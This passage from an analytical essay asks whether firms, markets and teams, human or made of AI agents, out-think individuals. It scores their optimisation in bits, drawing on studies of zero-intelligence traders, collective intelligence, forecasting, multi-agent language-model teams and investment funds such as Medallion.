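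The same test can show whether the goal belongs to the company or its chief executive. Suppose the chief executive's personal interests predict 90 per cent of the decisions. The total falls to 569 bits, so the company looks like the chief executive's tool. But if five chief executives ran the company in turn, we would have to describe five sets of interests, and the total would rise to 969 bits. The company's own goal, at 822 bits, would then be the better explanation. This agrees with a comment under *Optimization* that most things we usefully call optimisers have preferences that outlast our observations of them.

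Sometimes we can recognise optimisation without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible, high-temperature superconductors. We could tell that they were an excellent way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. A visitor to a well-run warehouse can see that somebody has worked out how to move parcels quickly, whether the company's ultimate goal is profit, growth or a comfortable life for its managers. But the visitor still wouldn't know whether the company came up with the solution itself, got it from a consultant or copied it from a competitor.

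### Survival without a plan

A company may also do well without anybody having planned its success. Blume and Easley (2007) observe in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximise profits with full knowledge of technology and prices. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists could do without this assumption. He wrote that there would be profits even in a world of stupid people. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the greatest possible profit.

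Alchian separated selection from foresight by imagining thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might admire their judgement. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has chosen a new road.

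Long survival isn't proof of skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would remain after a thousand. (The standard formula gives about 80 and 8.) So we can't infer skill from a company's survival for a century until we know how many companies started out with it and what risks they took.

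The adjustment for uncoordinated guesses applies here too. If a million start-ups try different things at random, we should take about 20 bits off the score of the most successful one before crediting it with any foresight.

Alchian didn't think businesspeople really act at random, and he added imitation and trial and error to his model. But he thought success came mainly from the variety of things people tried, which he called "a blanketing shotgun process" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2019).

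The idea that market selection does the optimising, rather than the firm, is more plausible for restaurants than for airliners. Thousands of restaurants open every year with different menus, and many close. Aircraft manufacturers try far fewer designs, and a new airliner normally flies on its first attempt. That requires planning, although the designers have also learned from a century of crashes.

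Companies can use selection internally too. Suppose an online shop tries 1,000 random versions of its payment page and keeps the one that brings in the most sales. The best of 1,000 random candidates again averages 10.8 bits, even if no one understands why the winning page works. The shop deserves credit for the result because it set up the trial and chose what to count as success. If 1,000 shops each try one version and all but the best go bankrupt, the result is equally good, but their customers did the selecting.

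### Markets of random traders

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much a market can achieve when its members don't think. They replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. They measured allocative efficiency, the total gain from trade as a percentage of the maximum possible.

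Suppose three buyers value an item at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers can supply it for $2, $5 and $9. The total gain is largest, at $11, when the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers. If all six trade, the gain is only $6, or 55 per cent of the maximum, because including the $4 buyer and the $9 seller loses $5.

When Gode and Sunder stopped the programs from buying above their values or selling below their costs, efficiency rose to nearly 100 per cent. In the example, the $9 seller could then trade only with the $10 buyer, and the $4 buyer only with the $2 seller. Random bidding still favours buyers who value the item more, because a $10 buyer can make bids that a $4 buyer can't. Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

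*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the result but finds that it depends crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the market's rules. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, writes that traders' intelligence affects some market outcomes but not others.

Allocative efficiency also takes the goods, costs and values as given. Random traders can get existing phones to the people who value them most, but they can't design a phone. The experiment is good evidence that a group can reach an excellent result that none of its members understands or wants. It doesn't show that markets achieve everything this way, and whoever wrote the auction's rules deserves some of the credit.

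### Who gets the credit for the iPhone?

Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007. To score this achievement in bits, we have to decide whose contribution we are measuring and what would have happened without it. Suppose we remove somebody from the world at the start of 2005 and ask how likely it is that anyone would have sold a comparable phone by a given date. The probabilities in this table are invented:

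| Removed in 2005 | Comparable phone by mid-2007 | Comparable phone by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs | 1 in 8 (3 bits) | 15 in 16 (0.1 bits) |
| Apple | 1 in 32 (5 bits) | 3 in 4 (0.4 bits) |
| Apple and all other phone makers | 1 in 1,000 (10 bits) | 1 in 8 (3 bits) |
| The whole electronics industry | 1 in a billion (30 bits) | 1 in a million (20 bits) |

Apple scores 5 bits if the goal was to have the phone by 2007, but only 0.4 if 2012 would have been soon enough. Jobs's score also depends on when we remove him. If we remove him before he co-founded Apple in 1976, there may be no Apple, and he gets credit for most of what the company did.

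The table also reflects the point of view of customers, for whom a similar phone made by Nokia would have been just as good. It would not have been as good for Apple's shareholders, and a fairer comparison for them is what they would have earned by investing the same money elsewhere.

Contributors' separate scores don't add up to their joint score either. Suppose two rival firms are each 90 per cent likely to produce a phone, and without both of them the chance is 1 in 1,000. Removing either firm leaves the other, so each scores only 0.15 bits, although together they score about 10. If the phone instead needs both a phone maker and a chip maker, removing either reduces the chance to 1 in 1,000, so each scores about 10 bits, and their separate scores add up to twice their joint score.

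The Shapley value, game theory's standard way to divide such credit, averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. It gives each firm about 5 bits in both cases. The shares now add up to the total, but we can no longer tell from them that one of the rivals was dispensable and the chip maker wasn't. With real companies, we would also need to estimate the probability of success for every combination of participants.

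Society also deserves some of the credit, which is partly why Yudkowsky speaks of "optimization processes" and not just optimisers. In his comment on nuclear power plants under *Optimization*, he added that much extra effort is concentrated at the end of the problem. That final effort distinguishes one firm from another. Apple, Nokia and BlackBerry all had access to the same physics, the same mobile networks and many of the same suppliers, so none of these explains why Apple was first.

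The chip factories, glassmakers and mobile networks do matter when someone compares Apple with a single person. Without them, Apple's engineers couldn't make a working smartphone any more than one engineer could.

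## Which tasks groups do better than individuals

A company that beats individuals at making phones might not beat them at anything else. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that a company's advantage depends on whether people can do the work in parallel. He considers corporations strongly superhuman at tasks that thousands of paid people can divide among themselves. At other tasks, he expects them to perform anywhere from below human level to the level of a very good human.

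His example of a parallel task is designing an airliner. The best one that Boeing can design is probably far superior to the best that any single Boeing engineer could. For the opposite case, he imagines a company the size of Microsoft having to play the board game Go in 2010. It could find its strongest player and let that person choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't play much better than that, so it would lose to the world champion. (The date matters because a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and a company could now win by running such a program.)

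The airliner example doesn't hold total working time equal. Five thousand engineers working on a design for five years put in about 625 full careers of work, so the example shows that organisation lets people design an airliner within a human lifetime. It doesn't show that Boeing thinks more deeply than its engineers.

Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. In his view, corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their chief executive. He gives no data for this, but one reason to expect it is that whether a strategic decision is good depends on the company's other decisions. If one person sets prices and another decides how many factories to build, they need to know each other's choices.

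### Ways of combining minds

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked how a company could combine ordinary minds into something cleverer. The simplest way is specialisation. If one person designs a rocket's engines, another its structure and a third its electronics, the team is good at more things than any human could be. Miles objects that this gives the team superhuman breadth without superhuman depth, since the engines are only as good as a human engine designer can make them. This slightly understates the benefit of specialisation, because someone who has worked on nothing but engines for thirty years is better at them than she would otherwise have been, though still no better than a human can be.

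Some tasks don't divide among specialists. For those, everyone can suggest an idea and the group can keep the best. Miles simulated this by giving each person's idea a quality drawn from a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The exact averages for such a curve are:

| People who each suggest one idea | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
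| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 7 billion | 228 |

(Miles quoted smaller gains, which would fit a standard deviation of roughly half that size.)

This is the same slow growth we found when people guess at an indivisible task. A thousand people are clearly better than one, but going from a thousand to all of humanity adds about as much as going from one to a thousand.

Miles points out that even this is too optimistic. People who went to the same universities and read the same reports tend to have the same ideas. If half the variance in quality is common to everyone, the best of 1,000 ideas averages 146 instead of 165. Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. If the manager's ratings correlate at only 0.5 with true quality, the idea the manager picks averages 123, which is less than ten people with independent ideas and a perfect judge would achieve.

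Miles's example of a good idea that people fail to recognise is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but Miles says it more or less won the game. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested it, her managers would almost certainly have rejected it.

The last method is to divide the work so that it finishes sooner. Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each. They can't divide a simulation by time in the same way, because whoever calculates the hundredth second needs the result of the ninety-ninth. Most projects include some work that can be divided and some that has to happen in sequence. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, a thousand people can finish it at most ten times as fast as one person.

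Miles therefore distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond to a single request. Companies can have superhuman throughput, but they can't respond faster than the people who make their decisions, and they are usually much slower.

### Kasparov against the World

Both Yudkowsky and Miles cite a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet in 1999. He played White against the World Team, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who chose each of their moves by plurality vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

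In practice, a small group researched the moves that the World Team's 50,000 members voted on. Several young experts recommended a move before each vote, and for most of the game the voters followed one of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, who drew on analysis that other players posted online.

Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. The typical voter could not have made him work that hard, so the group played far better than its average member. It is unclear whether it also played better than its best member, because neither Krush nor the other strong contributors played Kasparov alone under the same conditions.

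Kasparov's victory is weak evidence that the World Team was a much weaker player than he was. If, for example, he would have won 40 per cent of such games against an equally strong opponent and 80 per cent against a much weaker one, his win only doubles the odds that the team was much weaker rather than equally strong, which is one bit of evidence. Each side also had an advantage unrelated to playing strength. The World Team had vastly more hours of thinking time, but it discussed its plans on a public forum where Kasparov could read them.

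Voting on every move is also a poor way to carry out a plan. Players who want to attack may win one vote and players who want to defend the next, which can leave Black in a position that suits neither plan. Governing boards that vote on one question at a time have the same problem. The game therefore tested one way of combining chess players, and a better way might have produced stronger play from the same people.

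### A general factor in group performance

Chess is a single task, but superintelligence requires ability at many. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups.

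Harvard Kennedy School's research summary *Evidence from a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* describes two studies that randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people solved puzzles, negotiated, made moral decisions and brainstormed.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and a single factor, which the researchers called *c*, explained 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores. The baseline for that figure is at least 20 per cent, because with five tasks one factor would explain that much even if the tasks had nothing in common.

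The researchers also checked whether *c* predicted performance on a further task. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a 2025 paper on pairs, reports correlations of 0.52 for draughts on a computer and 0.28 for an architectural design task, so *c* accounted for about 27 per cent of the differences between groups at draughts and 8 per cent at design. The correlation between *c* and the members' average intelligence was only 0.15. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions and took roughly equal turns in conversation.

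If this is right, a firm could become more capable by improving how its people work together, without hiring cleverer ones. But Credé and Howardson argued in 2017 that the evidence for a general factor was weak, partly because groups that make little effort do badly at everything. The effect could be large. Suppose scores on two tasks are unrelated among groups that try, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 on each. If one group in ten makes little effort and averages 30 on both, that difference in effort alone makes the scores correlate at 0.26 across all the groups, which is nearly the correlation Woolley and colleagues found.

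Two reviews from 2021 reached different conclusions. Riedl and colleagues, a team that included Woolley, pooled data from many studies and reported a robust factor that depended more on how groups collaborated than on their members' skill. *g versus c* reviewed 19 samples with 1,359 groups and found that Woolley or her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while all independent attempts had partly or completely failed. In one of the successful attempts, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, one factor explained 49 per cent of the variance for groups that met in person and 41 per cent for groups online.

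This pattern may arise because Woolley's collaborators are better at running these tests, which are long and involve many different tasks, rather than because anyone did anything wrong. But conclusions that depend on the factor should stay tentative until independent teams can reproduce it reliably. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study, also found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, skill at reading emotions or the share of women in a group. It cites earlier meta-analyses in which members' average intelligence correlated with group performance at 0.31, about twice the 0.15 correlation with *c* that Woolley and colleagues found.

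The dispute has limited bearing on whether organisations are superintelligent, because a general factor only describes how groups differ from one another. The 192 groups could have shown a strong *c* factor even if every group had done worse at every task than its best member would have done alone. The groups also had at most five or six members and worked together for hours, whereas a firm can have thousands of members who work together for decades.

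### Forecasting teams

Forecasting allows a better comparison with individuals, because researchers can score a person and a team on the same questions. Averaging forecasts that people make alone also gives a natural version of the uncoordinated crowd.

Averaging forecasts helps even if the forecasters never talk to each other. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, and it happens. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the truth, which here is 100 per cent. The five errors average 0.11, while the average forecast, 70 per cent, has an error of 0.3² = 0.09. In general, the error of the average forecast equals the average error minus the variance of the forecasts, so it is lower than the average error unless everyone agrees. Individual members can still do better, as the person who said 90 per cent did here with an error of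 0.01.

A team's discussions deserve credit only if they improve on this average. They can do this when the members know different things. Suppose two people first think an event is as likely as not. Each then learns a separate fact that makes the event three times as likely to happen as not, so both forecast 75 per cent, and so does their average. If they tell each other what they know, they can multiply the odds to get nine to one, or 90 per cent. But if both learned the same fact from the same newspaper article, 75 per cent was already the right forecast and talking doesn't improve it.

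The largest study of forecasting teams is the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events. The project randomly assigned some to work alone and others to teams that discussed the questions online, and the teams were more accurate on average. Because the assignment was random, the teams' advantage can't have come from having more skilled members.

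The teams' advantage might have come from working harder. Volunteers chose their own hours, and people whose teammates can see their forecasts may well do more research. The project also put its most accurate forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams of their own, and these did better still. That result mixes the effect of teamwork with the effect of selecting excellent people, so it is weaker evidence about groups in general. Forecasts also have a deadline, after which everyone can see who was right. Most corporate strategies have no such test, and a company may never learn whether the option it rejected would have done better.

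### AI agents with equal computation

Experimenters cannot control how much each person thinks, so they cannot exactly equalise the resources of human groups and individuals. They can come close with AI agents, which in these experiments are language models that work through a task in steps, sometimes with tools such as a web browser. A researcher can give the same questions to one copy of a model and to a team of copies, then count the tokens, or fragments of words, that each side processes. Unlike in human studies, the team has no abler members and no extra effort goes uncounted.

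Many studies of AI teams don't use this advantage. They compare several agents with one agent that answers once, much as people compare Apple with a single engineer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to find out how much of the teams' success came from communication. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, had five agents answer a question, then debate for two rounds. Across 14 combinations of models and tests, the average accuracy was:

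| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, answering once | 67.0% |
| Five agents that debate | 71.5% |
| A majority vote of five agents that don't communicate | 74.7% |

The debating team appeared to do better than a single agent, but on average it did worse than a vote on the answers the agents had given before they debated. The vote also took less computation because it didn't require a debate.

Most of the other studies had similar results. A team beat a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it was no longer ahead when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared it with several independent answers from the model. Across the eight studies that compared teams with repeated answers or limited both sides' resources, teams did 4.2 percentage points worse on average. In the ninth study, teams did 2 points better, but the study matched computation only roughly. Six of the nine studies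 were sceptical audits, so the average doesn't show how often teams help in the literature as a whole.

Debate can also make agents agree on a wrong answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, which used a small model and a test of general knowledge and reasoning, five debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with only 2.4 per cent for five agents that didn't communicate.

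Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched the two sides more directly. They set a limit on the tokens used for thinking and either gave the whole allowance to one agent or divided it among several. The questions required the agents to connect several facts, for example to find the birthplace of the director of a particular film. These are the average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions:

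| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Several agents and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither single agents nor teams can reason usefully. At 1,000, the single agent does better, presumably because splitting the tokens leaves each team member too few to finish a line of thought. At 10,000, the differences almost disappear, because a single agent gains little from further thinking and the teams catch up. The teams did no better even though they typically used more tokens than the single agents within the same limits.

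### Where coordination helped and where it hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested more varied work. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 set-ups. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. Centralised teams had a manager, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams did both. The last two columns give the change relative to one agent:

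| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Using a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Over all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 per cent, which hides nearly everything of interest.

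The two extremes fit Yudkowsky's distinction well. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another a company's filings and a third its operations, before the manager combined their findings. In Minecraft, an agent has to make objects from the materials it holds, and each step changes what it can do next. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. In a team, the manager assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the object, although only the third job was needed.

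The gains are harder to interpret than the losses because the teams seem to have used more computation than the single agents. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of steps and report that every system had the same average allowance of reasoning tokens. But in their results, single agents took 7.2 turns per task, while teams took between 11.4 and 44.3. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

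Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a sensible rule for such cases. A team must beat an opponent that used at least as many resources to show that coordination helps, but failing to beat an opponent that used no more is enough to show that it doesn't. By this rule, the losses in Minecraft count against coordination, because the teams lost despite taking more turns. The 81 per cent gain in financial analysis may be partly due to extra computation. To find out how much, one would have to give the single agent three times as many tokens or let it try three times.

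The independent teams are also weaker than the uncoordinated crowd in our earlier calculations, because the program that joined their answers didn't compare them or take a vote. A managed team may therefore beat an independent one only because somebody chose between the answers.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less left to gain. But on the office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time and debating teams still did slightly better. The effect of adding agents to an already successful system was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tested 19 effects, which weakens the evidence for a clear threshold.

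Their evidence on how much work coordination adds is more straightforward. By their estimate, doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3, and a team of ten would need 157 turns where one agent needs 7. They tested teams of no more than nine, so this may not hold for a thousand agents. Human firms also avoid some of the extra work by not having everyone talk to everyone. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a milder pattern in teams that build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose after that, while total tokens rose throughout.

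### When nobody has all the information

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to match or beat a team. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that if one agent has all the relevant information, its messages to others can't contain more information about the answer than it already has. An ideal reasoner with the full information could imitate whatever the team would do with those messages, so it could never do worse.

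The argument assumes that the single agent uses its information perfectly. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it can't by corrupting the text that the agents had to read. When they replaced 30 per cent of the text with random words, one agent still did better than a team whose members worked in sequence, but at 70 per cent the team was clearly better. When they deleted text or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent generally matched or beat the team, so the team's advantage seems to depend on having misleading material to filter out.

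The assumption fails completely when each member knows something the others don't, as is normal in a company. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong choice and members can find the right one only by sharing what each knows privately. Human groups often fail these tasks because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

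Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five AI agents a task of this kind with four candidates to choose from. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one. A vote of five agents that didn't communicate was right 7.7 per cent of the time. A vote of 30 answers was right 1 per cent of the time, because when the evidence is misleading, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. When the agents debated, they were right 18.2 per cent of the time, using about as much computation as the 30 answers.

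So communication beat uncoordinated attempts here, as it can in theory. But the communicating agents' success rate of 18.2 per cent was below the 25 per cent expected from picking a candidate at random. The agents did better, at 24.8 per cent, when the experimenter replaced their colleagues' messages with messages about other questions. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. A single agent that saw every fact was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

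This result comes from one small model, and a more capable one might share its facts more reliably. But a company usually can't give one person all the facts, the option that scored 92.5 per cent, because no employee could learn everything that 100,000 colleagues know. Even an organisation that wastes most of its members' knowledge may therefore make better decisions than any of them could alone.

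## Investment funds as a test case

Experimenters can give an AI agent and a team of its copies the same resources, but they can't do this with large human organisations. Investment funds come closer than most organisations to allowing such a comparison. A fund's goal is to make money for its investors, who know how much capital it has. An index fund is an obvious baseline, because investors could have put the same money into one. It holds every share in a market in proportion to its value, without trying to pick winners.

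The index is hard to beat. If a share is worth $20 and sells for $15, anyone who knows this can buy it, and the buying pushes up the price until the bargain disappears. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices therefore already reflect the available information and nobody can predictably do better than the market. This can't be exactly true, because if research never paid, nobody would do any and prices would stop reflecting the information. But to beat the index, a fund has to know something that thousands of well-paid competitors have missed.

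Funds also can't all beat the market. Investors together own the whole market, so if those in index funds get the market's return before costs, everyone else must average the same. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, call this constraint equilibrium accounting. If every investor who picks shares became twice as clever, their average return before costs would still match the index. Returns can therefore show which funds are better than others, but not how clever funds are in general.

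### Ten winning years in a row

The probability of a fund beating the median fund ten years running by chance is 1 in 1,024, which corresponds to 10 bits. But if 10,000 funds choose their shares at random, about ten of them will do it. The adjustment for uncoordinated guesses subtracts 13.3 bits from the score of the best of 10,000 funds, so a ten-year streak leaves no bits to attribute to skill. A twenty-year streak would be different, because the chance that any of the 10,000 would manage it by luck is only about 1 per cent.

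The adjustment has to count every fund that started, including those that have since closed. Suppose a company sets up 16 small funds with its own money. On average, one of them will beat the median four years in a row by luck. The company can then open that one to the public, advertise its record and quietly close the rest. Fama and French reduce this problem by ignoring a fund until it reaches $5 million in assets.

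### Luck and skill in mutual funds

Fama and French studied 3,156 actively managed American mutual funds between 1984 and 2006. For each fund they estimated alpha, its average return above that of a passive portfolio with a similar mix of shares. Weighted by size, the funds earned about the same as the passive portfolios before fees and about 1 per cent a year less after fees.

That average could hide some very good managers and some very bad ones. To find out, Fama and French worked out how widely alphas would vary through luck alone. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, which left a fund with the same ups and downs but no true advantage. They then drew 273 months at random, with repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again from those months. After doing this 10,000 times, they compared the simulated funds with the real ones at each rank. The figures here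 are alphas divided by their standard errors, so that a short, erratic record counts for less than a long, steady one:

| Rank among funds | Luck alone | Real funds before fees | Real funds after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.19 | −2.84 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.01 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 3.03 | 2.47 |

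After fees, real funds did worse than luck alone would predict at almost every rank. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3 per cent a year. The simulated funds had no true advantage, yet the fund at that rank did better in about nine out of ten simulations. Fama and French expect a portfolio of cheap index funds to do about as well as the top 3 per cent of past winners.

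Before fees, the results of real funds vary more than luck can explain, at both the top and the bottom. Fama and French estimate that true alphas have a standard deviation of about 1.25 per cent a year. About one fund in six would then have a true alpha above 1.25 per cent, and about one in 43 above 2.5 per cent.

This skill is hard to detect because the standard error of a typical fund's alpha is 3.4 per cent a year, nearly three times the size of the skill itself. On these figures, skill accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in measured alphas. If a typical fund has beaten its benchmark by 5 percentage points a year before fees, the best estimate of its true advantage is about 0.6 points.

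Fama and French may have understated the amount of skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, point out that a fund with two years of data could end up with only one in a simulation. Short records produce extreme results, so the simulations overstate the effect of luck. Harvey and Liu also found that an earlier method, which had suggested that many managers were skilled, tends to find skill where there is none. With corrected simulations, their estimate of skill falls between those two results.

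### What private information is worth

Even when a fund has skill, its returns don't directly show how much it knows. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found an exact link between returns and information in a simple case. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before other people hear them. The teams are evenly matched and bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler can stake all his money on each game and double it. His wealth then grows at the same rate as he receives information, 1 bit per game.

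If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest *average* wealth, but sooner or later the gambler will almost certainly lose it all. Kelly showed that wealth grows fastest in the long run if someone who is right with probability *q* stakes a fraction 2*q* − 1 of it each time. The growth rate is then:

> growth in bits per bet = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

This is also the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Shannon defined it. If the wire is right 60 per cent of the time, it carries 0.029 bits per game. The gambler can turn all of this into growth, but only with the right stake:

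| Share of wealth staked on each game | Long-run growth in bits per game |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 |
| 20% | 0.029 |
| 40% | −0.004 |
| 100% | certain ruin |

Shares are more complicated than baseball bets. Barron and Cover (1988), in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, proved that in a general stock market each bit of information can at most double an investor's wealth, comparing the best portfolio with the information to the best portfolio without it. They also proved that if an investor has no secret source but has more accurate beliefs than other people, the investor's advantage can't exceed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the mistaken ones.

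The information in these results is an average over everything the wire might report. It differs from a bit of *evidence*, which doubles the odds of one particular event. *The log-returns are not linear in the bits*, a LessWrong post, shows that the profit from a bit of evidence depends on the market's odds. If the market puts the chance of an event at 1 in 2 and your evidence doubles the odds, the best bet gives growth of about 0.08 bits. If the market puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, the same evidence gives only about 0.0006 bits, because the event is still very unlikely.

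### Medallion

The Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, is the best-known exception to the finding that funds rarely beat the market. The firm was founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. The fund trades by computer and is open only to employees and a few other people connected to the firm. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that it returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. After fees, the average was 39 per cent.

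Trading Game's *Why the Medallion Fund is the Greatest Money-Making Machine of All Time* gives rounded figures for what $1 would have become over those 31 years in the fund, in the S&P 500 index and in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company. Each doubling relative to the index is 1 bit:

| | Value of $1 after 31 years | Bits above the index | Bits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | $20 | 0 | 0 |
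| Berkshire Hathaway | $100 | 2.3 | 0.07 |
| Medallion after fees | over $20,000 | about 10 | 0.3 |
| Medallion before fees | about $6.7 million | about 18 | 0.6 |

(The last row assumes compound growth of 66 per cent a year. If that figure is a simple average of the annual returns, the true number of bits is slightly lower.)

By comparison, a mutual fund with a true alpha of 1.25 per cent gains about 0.02 bits a year before fees.

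Fees remove nearly half of Medallion's bits. Only the return after fees matters for judging whether the fund was a good investment. The return before fees is the better starting point for measuring the fund's skill, since the firm's staff earned that money even if they kept part of it. But that return doesn't account for the cost of the firm's researchers and computers, so a measure of skill given resources would fall somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 bits.

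Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, can raise growth without any private information. Suppose the index returns 6 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 16 per cent. If an investor borrows enough to double their holding, their wealth will grow about 2 percentage points a year faster in the long run, which is about 0.03 bits. Medallion borrows heavily, so an index fund that also borrows would be a fairer comparison, but using one makes little difference to Medallion's score. Leverage matters more for interpreting the 66 per cent. If a fund borrows nine dollars for every one of its own, its positions need to earn only about 6 per cent more than the cost of borrowing for it to make 60 per cent on its capital. A 10 per cent fall in those positions would eliminate that capital.

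A risky strategy can also look skilful until it fails. For example, a fund might sell insurance against a crash that has a 3 per cent chance of happening each year. It would have a 39 per cent chance of going 31 years without a crash.

But hidden risk can't easily explain returns as high as Medallion's. At fair odds, gambling doesn't change an investor's expected wealth relative to the index. If more than one investor in 1,000 multiplied their relative wealth by 1,000, the average would rise, so the chance of doing this by luck is at most 1 in 1,000. For Medallion's return before fees, the limit is about 1 in 330,000. Even if 10,000 funds took the riskiest fair gambles, the expected number doing as well as Medallion would be at most about 0.03.

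The fund could reach 0.6 bits a year with only a slight edge on each trade. If it were right on 51 per cent of even-money bets, each bet would give it about 0.0003 bits, so it would need about 2,000 independent bets a year, or eight per trading day.

### Did Buffett have only a few bytes?

The commenter who estimated how much information a fortune could store also claimed that in 50 years Buffett hadn't managed more than a few bytes of information beyond what the average investor had.

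The comment's arithmetic is correct, but it overstates Buffett's lead. A lead of 25 per cent a year gives the 16 bits we found earlier, or 2 bytes. Berkshire's annual report for 2024 gives a compound gain of 19.9 per cent a year since 1965, against 10.4 per cent for the index. Berkshire's investors therefore ended up with about 140 times as much as they would have had from the index, which is just over 7 bits, or less than one byte.

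But the conclusion has the inequality backwards. Barron and Cover proved that a bit of information at most doubles wealth, so 7 bits of extra growth would require at least 7 bits of information, and Buffett could have had far more. Much of what an investor learns about a company is already reflected in the share price, so it earns nothing extra, and a cautious investor turns only part of the remainder into growth. The minimum could also be lower than 7 bits. Berkshire invests the premiums that its insurance businesses hold until they pay claims, which works like a cheap loan, and some of its growth may have been luck.

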